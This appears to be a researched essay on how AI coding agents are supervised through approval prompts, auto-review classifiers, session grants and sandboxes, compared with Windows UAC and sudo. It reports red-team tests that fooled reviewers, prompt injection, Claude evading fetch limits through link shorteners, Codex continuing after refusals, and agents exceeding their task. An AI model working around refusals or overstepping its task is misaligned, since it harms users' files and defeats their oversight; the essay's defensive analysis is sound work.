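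Attackers have a reason to study any check that replaces the user. Apollo Research, an AI safety testing company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode missed 12 percent of them at first, and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead Auto-review, the equivalent check in Codex, into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect checks like these ever to offer firm guarantees.

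In another test, Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, tried to redirect agents with hostile text in 72 scenarios, repeating each ten times. None of the attacks worked on the three Claude models it ran in auto mode. But fewer than one in a thousand worked on Anthropic's latest models with the checks off, so the test could reveal little about what auto mode added. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model. DeVaan's malware comparison for Windows 7 had a similar limitation.

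Anthropic also used a model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference, because the manual sessions may have involved riskier work. Anthropic advises people to review changes to live systems themselves, and it counted damage to those systems as serious.

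The evidence supports switching to auto mode for users who approve every prompt or have turned prompts off. Anthropic itself called it "arguably a regression" for users who review every action carefully.

### What a command's text leaves out

A UAC prompt shows a program's name but not what the program will do. An agent's prompt usually shows the exact command, which can be much more informative. For example, Alice can read a command and see that it would delete her Documents folder. For file edits, some agents show the old and new text together.

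But a short command can hide as much as a program's name does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the file setup.py contains. Similarly, the "npm test" in Alice's prompt runs whatever the project's settings define as its tests. If the agent has just changed those settings, the command may now do something else.

Long commands, by contrast, contain all the details, but many people can't work out what they do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in use show only a raw command on a single line, and more informative displays appear mainly with file edits and whole plans.

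Even a clear command may not contain what the user needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes this point about tasks with several steps. Suppose Alice approves copying a customer list into the project's folder and, an hour later, approves publishing the folder. Neither request looks alarming on its own, and she will notice that the second exposes the list only if she remembers the first.

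Rules based on a command's text have gaps too. Alice can forbid commands that begin with "git push", which sends code to another computer, but the same operation written as "git -C . push" doesn't match the rule. Anthropic warns that such a rule covers the form of the command Claude usually writes and isn't a security boundary around the program.

Software can check some of an action's effects before anyone decides whether to allow it. In auto mode, Claude Code checks whether the project contains unsaved changes before a command that would discard them, and passes the result to the classifier. It could show a person the same information. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether the user could undo the action and how.

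Better information wouldn't help people who don't look at it. In Anthropic's test, more than eight in ten testers approved the commands, even though they were clearly dangerous as written.

### How an agent differs from an installer

When Alice starts an installer, she has chosen that program and expects it to need approval. When she asks an agent to fix a bug, the agent chooses the steps. She can treat an unexpected UAC prompt as a warning, but an agent makes many requests she didn't foresee, and most of them are harmless.

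The user therefore also has to judge whether each step belongs to the task. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project). The agent prepared to delete branches from the shared server, although the user might have meant only the copies on their own computer. The agent was permitted to use the program that deletes branches, so a check on permissions alone would not have flagged the deletion.

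One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, staying within its permissions but exceeding its task. A standard user account or a sandbox can't prevent this unless someone sets its limits to match the task.

Much of the harm an agent can do also requires no elevation. It can delete Alice's documents or send them to someone else using the rights she already has. In the survey, 56.1 percent said they would never grant an agent root or sudo access. Refusing that access protects the operating system and other people's accounts, but not the user's own files. 61.7 percent said they would never grant access to sensitive data, but an agent running with a person's own rights may be able to read that data unless its software or a sandbox prevents it. UAC left the same gap, as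 Russinovich admitted in 2009, and it matters more with an agent because the agent's job is to work on the user's files.

Text that an agent reads can also change what it does, whereas an ordinary installer wouldn't treat a sentence in a web page as a command. In a technique called prompt injection, an attacker might put an instruction in a web page telling the agent to send the project's passwords to a certain address. An agent that follows the instruction becomes a confused deputy, like the Windows tools that malware misused, and checking its signature would help as little as it did with those tools.

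Claude Code scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if the text looks like such an attack. The classifier is a second check that can block the attempt to send the passwords without receiving the web page.

Refusing an agent's request doesn't necessarily end the attempt. If Alice clicks Cancel on a UAC prompt, the installer doesn't start, but an agent still has a task to finish and may look for another way. OpenAI considers this useful and reports that Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of Auto-review's refusals. But in Salerno and colleagues' study, Codex stopped asking and carried on after one participant refused several of its requests, and the participant couldn't tell whether its new approach respected those refusals. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around restrictions,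 for example by using link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool, though the known cases had minimal real-world impact.

A refusal can apply to one command or to everything that would have the same result. If Alice refuses to let an agent open her password file, she probably doesn't want it to copy the passwords from somewhere else either. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users specify which they mean when they refuse. In Manual mode, Claude Code lets people attach a reason to a refusal. The reason guides the model, but the software doesn't enforce it.

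Automated reviewers need a limit on repeated attempts for the same reason that UAC did. If auto mode blocks 89 percent of dangerous commands and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of three gets through is 1 − 0.89³, or about 30 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, because a classifier that blocks one version of a command will often block the next. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

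### The case for rare and specific prompts

One view is that approval prompts for agents repeat Microsoft's failure with Vista. Vista's designers at least expected prompts to become less frequent as people finished setting up their computers, whereas agents may produce more as they take on longer tasks. People approve nearly all agent prompts and often turn them off. In the only large test, they missed most of the dangerous ones. The prompts also let the company say that the user agreed, which was Schneier's complaint about Vista.

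The other view is that prompts fail when they interrupt people about everything but remain a useful check on a few important actions. Yan's participants stopped about 60 percent of the unwanted actions when they judged each one. Developers say they look more carefully at deletions. Anthropic and OpenAI also still use prompts. Users can make Claude Code ask before particular commands even in auto mode, and Codex always requires approval for actions that connected apps label as destructive. In OpenAI's count of 10,000 actions, Auto-review rejected seven, and Codex stopped to ask the user about three.

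The second view is more convincing because an automated check can raise the share of prompts that concern harmful actions. This reason has little to do with people's patience. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 actions are harmful, and a classifier flags 89 percent of those and 0.4 percent of the harmless ones, as in Anthropic's tests. It would flag 89 harmful actions and about 40 harmless ones. If the software then asked a person about only the flagged actions, about seven in ten prompts would concern harmful actions, compared with one in a hundred if it asked about everything. The other 11 harmful actions would run without a prompt.

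The calculation is less favourable when harm is rarer. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the person would see about 40 false alarms for each real danger. Real dangers would still make up a much larger share of prompts than one in 10,000, but people could get used to clicking yes. Nobody seems to have tested how well developers judge such rare prompts on their own projects over several weeks.

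## Session grants and separate accounts for AI agents

Agents also prompt less often when one answer covers later actions. Most coding agents offer this choice on the prompt itself, next to the option to approve a single action, so people make it in the middle of a task, often just to stop an interruption. Two options that look alike can also stay in effect for very different lengths of time.

### "This session" and "always"

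Suppose Alice's agent asks to run her project's tests with "npm test". In Claude Code, she can choose "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". The asterisk stands for any text, so her answer covers every command that begins with "npm test". According to Anthropic, Claude Code normally saves this rule in a settings file in the project's repository and applies it to all her later sessions there. Approval for further file edits, however, ends with the session. Claude Code offers a lasting option only when the prompt can show everything the option would allow.

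GitHub Copilot, a coding agent from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, lets users of the code editor VS Code approve an action once, for the session or always. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* explains that a lasting approval for a command covers either that exact command or any command that begins with the same words. For web requests, it covers one host, so approving example.com doesn't cover its subdomains. For files, it covers one file or a folder, which can include the whole repository. Reading and editing need separate approvals.

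Copilot CLI's session option is much broader. GitHub warns that if Copilot asks to delete one file with the "rm" command and the user approves rm for the rest of the session, Copilot can then run any rm command, including one that deletes everything in the folder. The approval expires when the session ends and doesn't return if the user resumes the session. But an agent can empty a folder in seconds, so the expiry wouldn't help much.

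OpenAI says Codex users can approve a single action or approve that type of action for the session. They can also add a command to a permanent list, and OpenAI's *Rules* explains that Codex then runs matching commands outside its sandbox without asking. Codex may suggest which opening words the rule should match, which means the agent's own software proposes how much the agent may do unsupervised. OpenAI tells users to check the suggestion carefully, though they probably want to get back to work.

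| Approval | What it covers | Where the software keeps it | When it ends | How to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, file edits | File edits | The current session | With the session | End the session |
| Claude Code, "don't ask again" for a command | Commands that match a pattern | Settings file in the repository | Never | Remove the rule with /permissions |
| Copilot in VS Code, "in this Session" | Similar commands, one host, or a file or folder | The current session | With the session | End the session |
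| Copilot in VS Code, "Always Allow" | The same | User settings, for commands and hosts on the user's own machine | Never | Edit or reset the saved approvals |
| Copilot CLI, rest of session | Any use of the tool | The running session | When the session stops | End the session |
| Codex, allow list | Commands with the same opening words | Rules file in the user's home folder | Never | Edit the file and restart Codex |

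The permanent approvals stay in force until somebody removes them. In Claude Code, a removal takes effect from the agent's next action, even in the middle of a task. Codex reads its rules only when it starts, so Alice has to restart it after deleting one.

### Compared with sudo's timestamp record

| | sudo's timestamp record | Coding agents' approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the grant | Sudo holds it for a user, in a file that only root can change | The agent's software holds it, often in a file that the user can change |
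| Which session it is tied to | One terminal session, by default | One agent session, one repository or all of a user's projects |
| Which actions it covers | Every command that the sudoers policy allows | Usually one kind of action |
| How long it lasts | Until five minutes pass without a sudo command | Until the session ends, or indefinitely |
| What the software logs | Every sudo command, by default | Varies. Codex can log approvals, but doesn't export the log by default |

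Ordinary programs can't alter sudo's record, but Alice's account can change Claude Code's settings file. If the agent runs a Python script without a sandbox, the script has her rights, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code's file rules don't apply to files a script opens by itself. So a malicious script could add a rule approving more commands in later sessions. Codex's sandbox makes this harder because commands inside it can't change the project's .codex folder, which Codex also reads rules from, or any files outside the project.

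Approvals for agents usually cover fewer actions than sudo's. Approving "npm test" doesn't let the agent install software, whereas entering a sudo password once covers everything the policy allows.

A permanent approval is more like sudo's NOPASSWD tag, because both cover named commands and never expire. But an administrator has to edit a policy file to add NOPASSWD, and probably thinks about the consequences, whereas Alice can create a permanent approval with one keypress while waiting for her tests to run.

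Such a rule can also allow more than it appears to. Anthropic gives the example of Devbox, a tool that runs other programs in a prepared environment. It warns that a rule allowing any command that starts with "devbox run" would also allow "devbox run rm -rf .", which tries to delete everything in the current folder. Gworek's 1985 manual warned of the same problem with programs that let users open a shell.

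Sudo logs commands even when it doesn't require a password. OpenAI says Codex can export a record of whether a person approved an action or a saved setting allowed it, but users have to turn this on. The difference matters after an accident. If Alice approved "npm test" in March and the agent runs a harmful version in June, the log should show that nobody reviewed the June command.

### Why five minutes is too long for an agent

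An agent that runs one command every ten seconds runs 30 in five minutes. If each command restarted the approval timeout, as it does with sudo, one approval would never expire at that pace and could cover 360 commands in an hour.

Suppose one command in 10,000 is harmful and the risks are independent. The chance that an approval lets through at least one harmful command is:

*1 − 0.9999ⁿ, where n is the number of commands it covers*

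This gives a risk of about 0.3 percent for 30 commands, 3.5 percent for 360, and 25 percent for an eight-hour day of 2,880. The assumed rate is only an illustration, but the risk grows with the number of commands, and an agent can run many before a timed grant expires.

A more basic problem is that an idle timeout only works if commands stop when the user walks away. An agent keeps working while Alice is at lunch, so its commands would keep renewing the approval.

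If the five minutes ran from the approval instead of the last command, each approval would cover at most 30 commands, but the agent would interrupt Alice about twelve times an hour. Restarting the clock only when Alice types something would come closer to sudo's original purpose, but the agent would have to stop whenever she left it to work alone.

Five minutes can also be too short. If the tests take six minutes to run, the approval expires before the agent can act on the results.

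### Limits by task, count, resource and damage

An approval that ends with the task comes closest to what the user agreed to. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) calls for agents on Windows to have rights that are "granular, specific and time bound". But it is hard to decide when a task has ended. In VS Code's Autopilot mode, the agent works until it decides the task is complete, while an experimental version leaves that decision to a second model. If approvals lasted until the agent decided it had finished, hostile text that misled the agent could also prolong its rights. The user could end the task manually, but would have to remember to do so, as with `sudo -k`.

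**Number of actions.** A limit on the number of actions is easy to explain and enforce. If the agent ran one command every ten seconds, an approval for 20 commands would last 200 seconds, so Alice would see 18 prompts an hour. Raising the limit to 100 would reduce this to about four. But listing a folder would count the same as deleting it, and one command can start a script that changes thousands of files. Counts work better for actions of roughly equal importance, such as sending emails.

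An approval can apply to one folder or website rather than to a particular wording of a command. This limits damage even when the agent writes a command that nobody expected, but someone has to work out in advance what the agent needs. How well the limit works also depends on how the software enforces it. Copilot CLI searches a command for text that resembles a file path, and GitHub warns that it can miss paths embedded in more complicated commands. The operating system can instead check which file a program opens, however the command is written.

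A limit on possible damage is simple to set for spending, because money is easy to count. Other harm is harder to measure, since publishing one line can be disastrous if it contains a password. Codex's Auto-review estimates the risk of each request it receives. According to OpenAI, it can approve low- and medium-risk actions, needs stronger evidence of the user's agreement for high-risk ones and refuses critical ones. A model makes this estimate and can be wrong. Software can sometimes check more reliably whether an action is reversible. OpenAI advises users to save their work often in version control, which keeps earlier copies of files, so that they can undo the agent's edits.

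Resource limits enforced by the operating system are the best starting point, because they work even when the user isn't paying attention and the model has misjudged the risk. Approvals within those limits could end with the session, and actions that people can't undo shouldn't get lasting approval. VS Code already lets users mark a tool so that its prompts don't include an option for lasting approval.

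Better limits also reduce the need for broad approvals. For people who see too many approval requests, OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends first adjusting the sandbox, for example by adding a folder that the agent regularly needs. It also recommends narrow rules such as "cargo test", which runs a Rust program's tests, over broad ones such as "python" or "curl".

### What went wrong when Codex shared the user's account

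UAC was weak partly because an administrator's elevated and ordinary programs ran under the same account. Many agents also run under their user's account.

In September 2025 Codex had no sandbox on Windows. Users could approve nearly every command, even ones that only read files, or let the agent do whatever it liked. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, describes how OpenAI, Wiesen's employer, looked for something better and rejected three existing Windows tools:

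- AppContainer, Windows' built-in sandbox, suits programs that know in advance what they need. A coding agent may run almost any developer tool.
- Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, would have separated Codex from the user's real project and tools. It also isn't available on Windows Home.
- Integrity levels could have confined Codex to folders marked as low integrity. But every other low-integrity process on the computer could then have changed the user's project too.

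OpenAI's first prototype ran commands in the user's own account with a restricted access token. The token's restricted list included an identifier that OpenAI had created for the sandbox. Windows let a command change a file only if both the user and at least one identifier on that list had permission. OpenAI gave its identifier permission to change the project's folder and any others the user had chosen. This worked well for files and didn't require administrator rights.

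The prototype didn't block network access reliably. It changed the settings that many programs consult before they connect to the internet so that they pointed to an address that led nowhere, but a program could ignore those settings. Windows Firewall would have been much harder to avoid, but it can't apply a rule only to processes with a particular restricted token. A rule for Alice's account would also have blocked her browser, and a rule for Python would have blocked her own Python programs.

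OpenAI therefore gave the sandbox two Windows accounts. The firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from one and doesn't restrict the other, so Codex can run each command in the appropriate account. Creating the accounts and firewall rules requires administrator rights at setup, but Codex doesn't need to elevate each command afterwards. That initial elevation seems worthwhile for a limit that works without further prompts. OpenAI still offers a version that uses the person's own account, but describes it as a fallback.

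The separate accounts protect files much less against reading than against changes. Windows normally stops one user from opening another's profile folder, which would have kept many developer tools from working in the sandbox. OpenAI's setup program therefore gives the sandbox accounts permission to read the real user's profile. A command in the sandbox can read Alice's private documents but can't change them, and only the network block stops it from sending them elsewhere. If she has permanently allowed "curl", a program that transfers data over the internet, to run outside the sandbox, the agent can read a document inside the sandbox and then send it with curl.

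A shared folder creates another gap, because the agent has to edit Alice's project and she will probably run the result with her own rights. If hostile text prompts the agent to add harmful code, that code may do nothing serious in the sandbox but delete her documents when she tests the program herself. UAC had a similar weakness, because elevated programs loaded files that ordinary programs could change.

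Codex closes part of this gap by making the project's .git folder read-only in its default sandbox. That folder can contain scripts called hooks, which the version-control program Git runs automatically, so a hook the agent had changed could run in Alice's account the next time she used Git. But Codex can't make the rest of the project read-only, because the agent's job is to edit it. Alice still has to review the changes or run the finished program in a sandbox too.

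### Agent accounts and workspaces in Windows

In October 2025 Microsoft announced separate Windows accounts for agents. The first agent to use them was Copilot Actions, an experimental assistant that clicks and types in ordinary programs. It works in an agent workspace, a separate Windows session with its own desktop, while the user keeps working in their own session. Its actions run under its own account, so Windows can distinguish them from the user's.

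Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) states that the workspace uses recognised security boundaries, which Microsoft promises to defend under its servicing criteria. It never made that promise for UAC. Microsoft's principles for agents also rule out administrator rights and any permission the user doesn't have.

The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, which enables it for everyone who uses the computer. An agent can ask for access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first test versions, turning on the feature gave agents access to all six. Microsoft says that since December 2025, users of newer test versions have been able to choose "Allow Always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" for each agent.

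The choice still covers the six folders together. Alice can't use it to share Pictures but keep Documents private, even if the agent is only sorting holiday photographs and Documents contains her tax records. "Allow Always" also has no expiry date, despite Microsoft's principle that agents' rights should be time bound.

Microsoft's support page for the workspace, last updated in December 2025, describes it as an experimental preview. The company's main announcements in 2026 concerned Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a system that lets developers and companies declare which files and network addresses an agent may use. Windows then enforces those limits. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced a preview in June with two kinds of isolation:

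- Process isolation restricts a program within the user's own environment. It starts quickly, and Copilot CLI already uses it for code that the agent generates.
- Session isolation runs the agent under a separate account, away from the user's desktop, clipboard and keyboard. The first version was for agents that don't need a desktop of their own.

Session isolation follows the lesson of UAC more closely, but it suits long-running work better than a quick series of code changes. Microsoft also planned to run agents in very small virtual machines, because research had shown that language models were getting better at escaping sandboxes.

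MXC became generally available on Windows 11 in October 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026). Millward's *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (2026) reported that policies for controlling it through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, would follow "soon". Microsoft presented MXC at its Ignite conference in November as a way for businesses to govern agents, according to Noureen's *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT* (2026).

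It's less clear how far Microsoft will commit to fixing security flaws in MXC. In June, its code repository carried a warning not to treat any of its configurations as a security boundary yet, according to RCPmag (2026). Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, calls it a "managed execution boundary", a term that carries no promise of security fixes. Companies should check the current servicing terms before relying on it, especially since Microsoft changed its description of Administrator Protection between announcing and releasing it.

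The October announcement gives the example of a developer who asks an agent to update a website. The agent needs to change the site's code and read the live server's configuration, but it might decide that changing the configuration is the quickest way to finish. MXC can allow the agent to read the configuration and block it from making changes, and the agent can't rewrite that policy. An approval prompt would leave the decision to the developer, who might not notice which file the command affects.

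A virtual machine can separate the agent from the user's computer altogether. Windows 365 for Agents, generally available since June 2026, runs each agent on a cloud computer that a company can discard if an attacker takes control of it. Microsoft says the damage then stays within that machine. This is true of local files, but an attacker could still do damage in other services the agent can sign in to.

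### Access that the user gave on purpose

Suppose Alice asks an agent to answer customers' emails and gives it access to her mailbox. One message contains hidden instructions to forward every invoice to an outside address. If the agent follows them, neither a separate Windows account nor a virtual machine will stop it. A rule that limits network addresses has to allow the connection to the mail server because the agent needs it for its real work, and the server receives a valid request to send an email.

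Passwords and access keys inside a container are exposed too. OpenAI warns that if people turn off Codex's own sandbox because they're already using a container, a malicious project can steal anything in that container, including their Codex login. The rest of the computer may be safe, but an attacker can use a stolen key from anywhere to access the online service it belongs to.

In VS Code, the sandbox restricts commands that the agent runs in the terminal, but Microsoft says it doesn't cover every tool. For example, an agent might delete a file from cloud storage through a connected service without running a terminal command. VS Code can show an approval prompt before such a tool runs, but not if the user has chosen "Allow all".

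The remedy is to give the agent a separate account on the online service as well. If the agent signs in as Alice, the mail server can't distinguish its messages from hers or give it fewer rights. If the agent had its own identity, a company could see what it did, restrict it to certain mailboxes and cut off its access without locking Alice out. In its October announcement, Microsoft promised that Entra, its sign-in service for organisations, would "soon" help distinguish agents' activity from people's.

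A separate identity makes misuse easier to trace, but it doesn't prevent misuse of the rights the agent still has. If the mail service allows it, Alice could let the agent write drafts but not send them. Hidden instructions could then produce a bad draft, but no invoice would go out until she pressed Send. She would have to read every draft, though, and after fifty good ones she might send the next without reading it.
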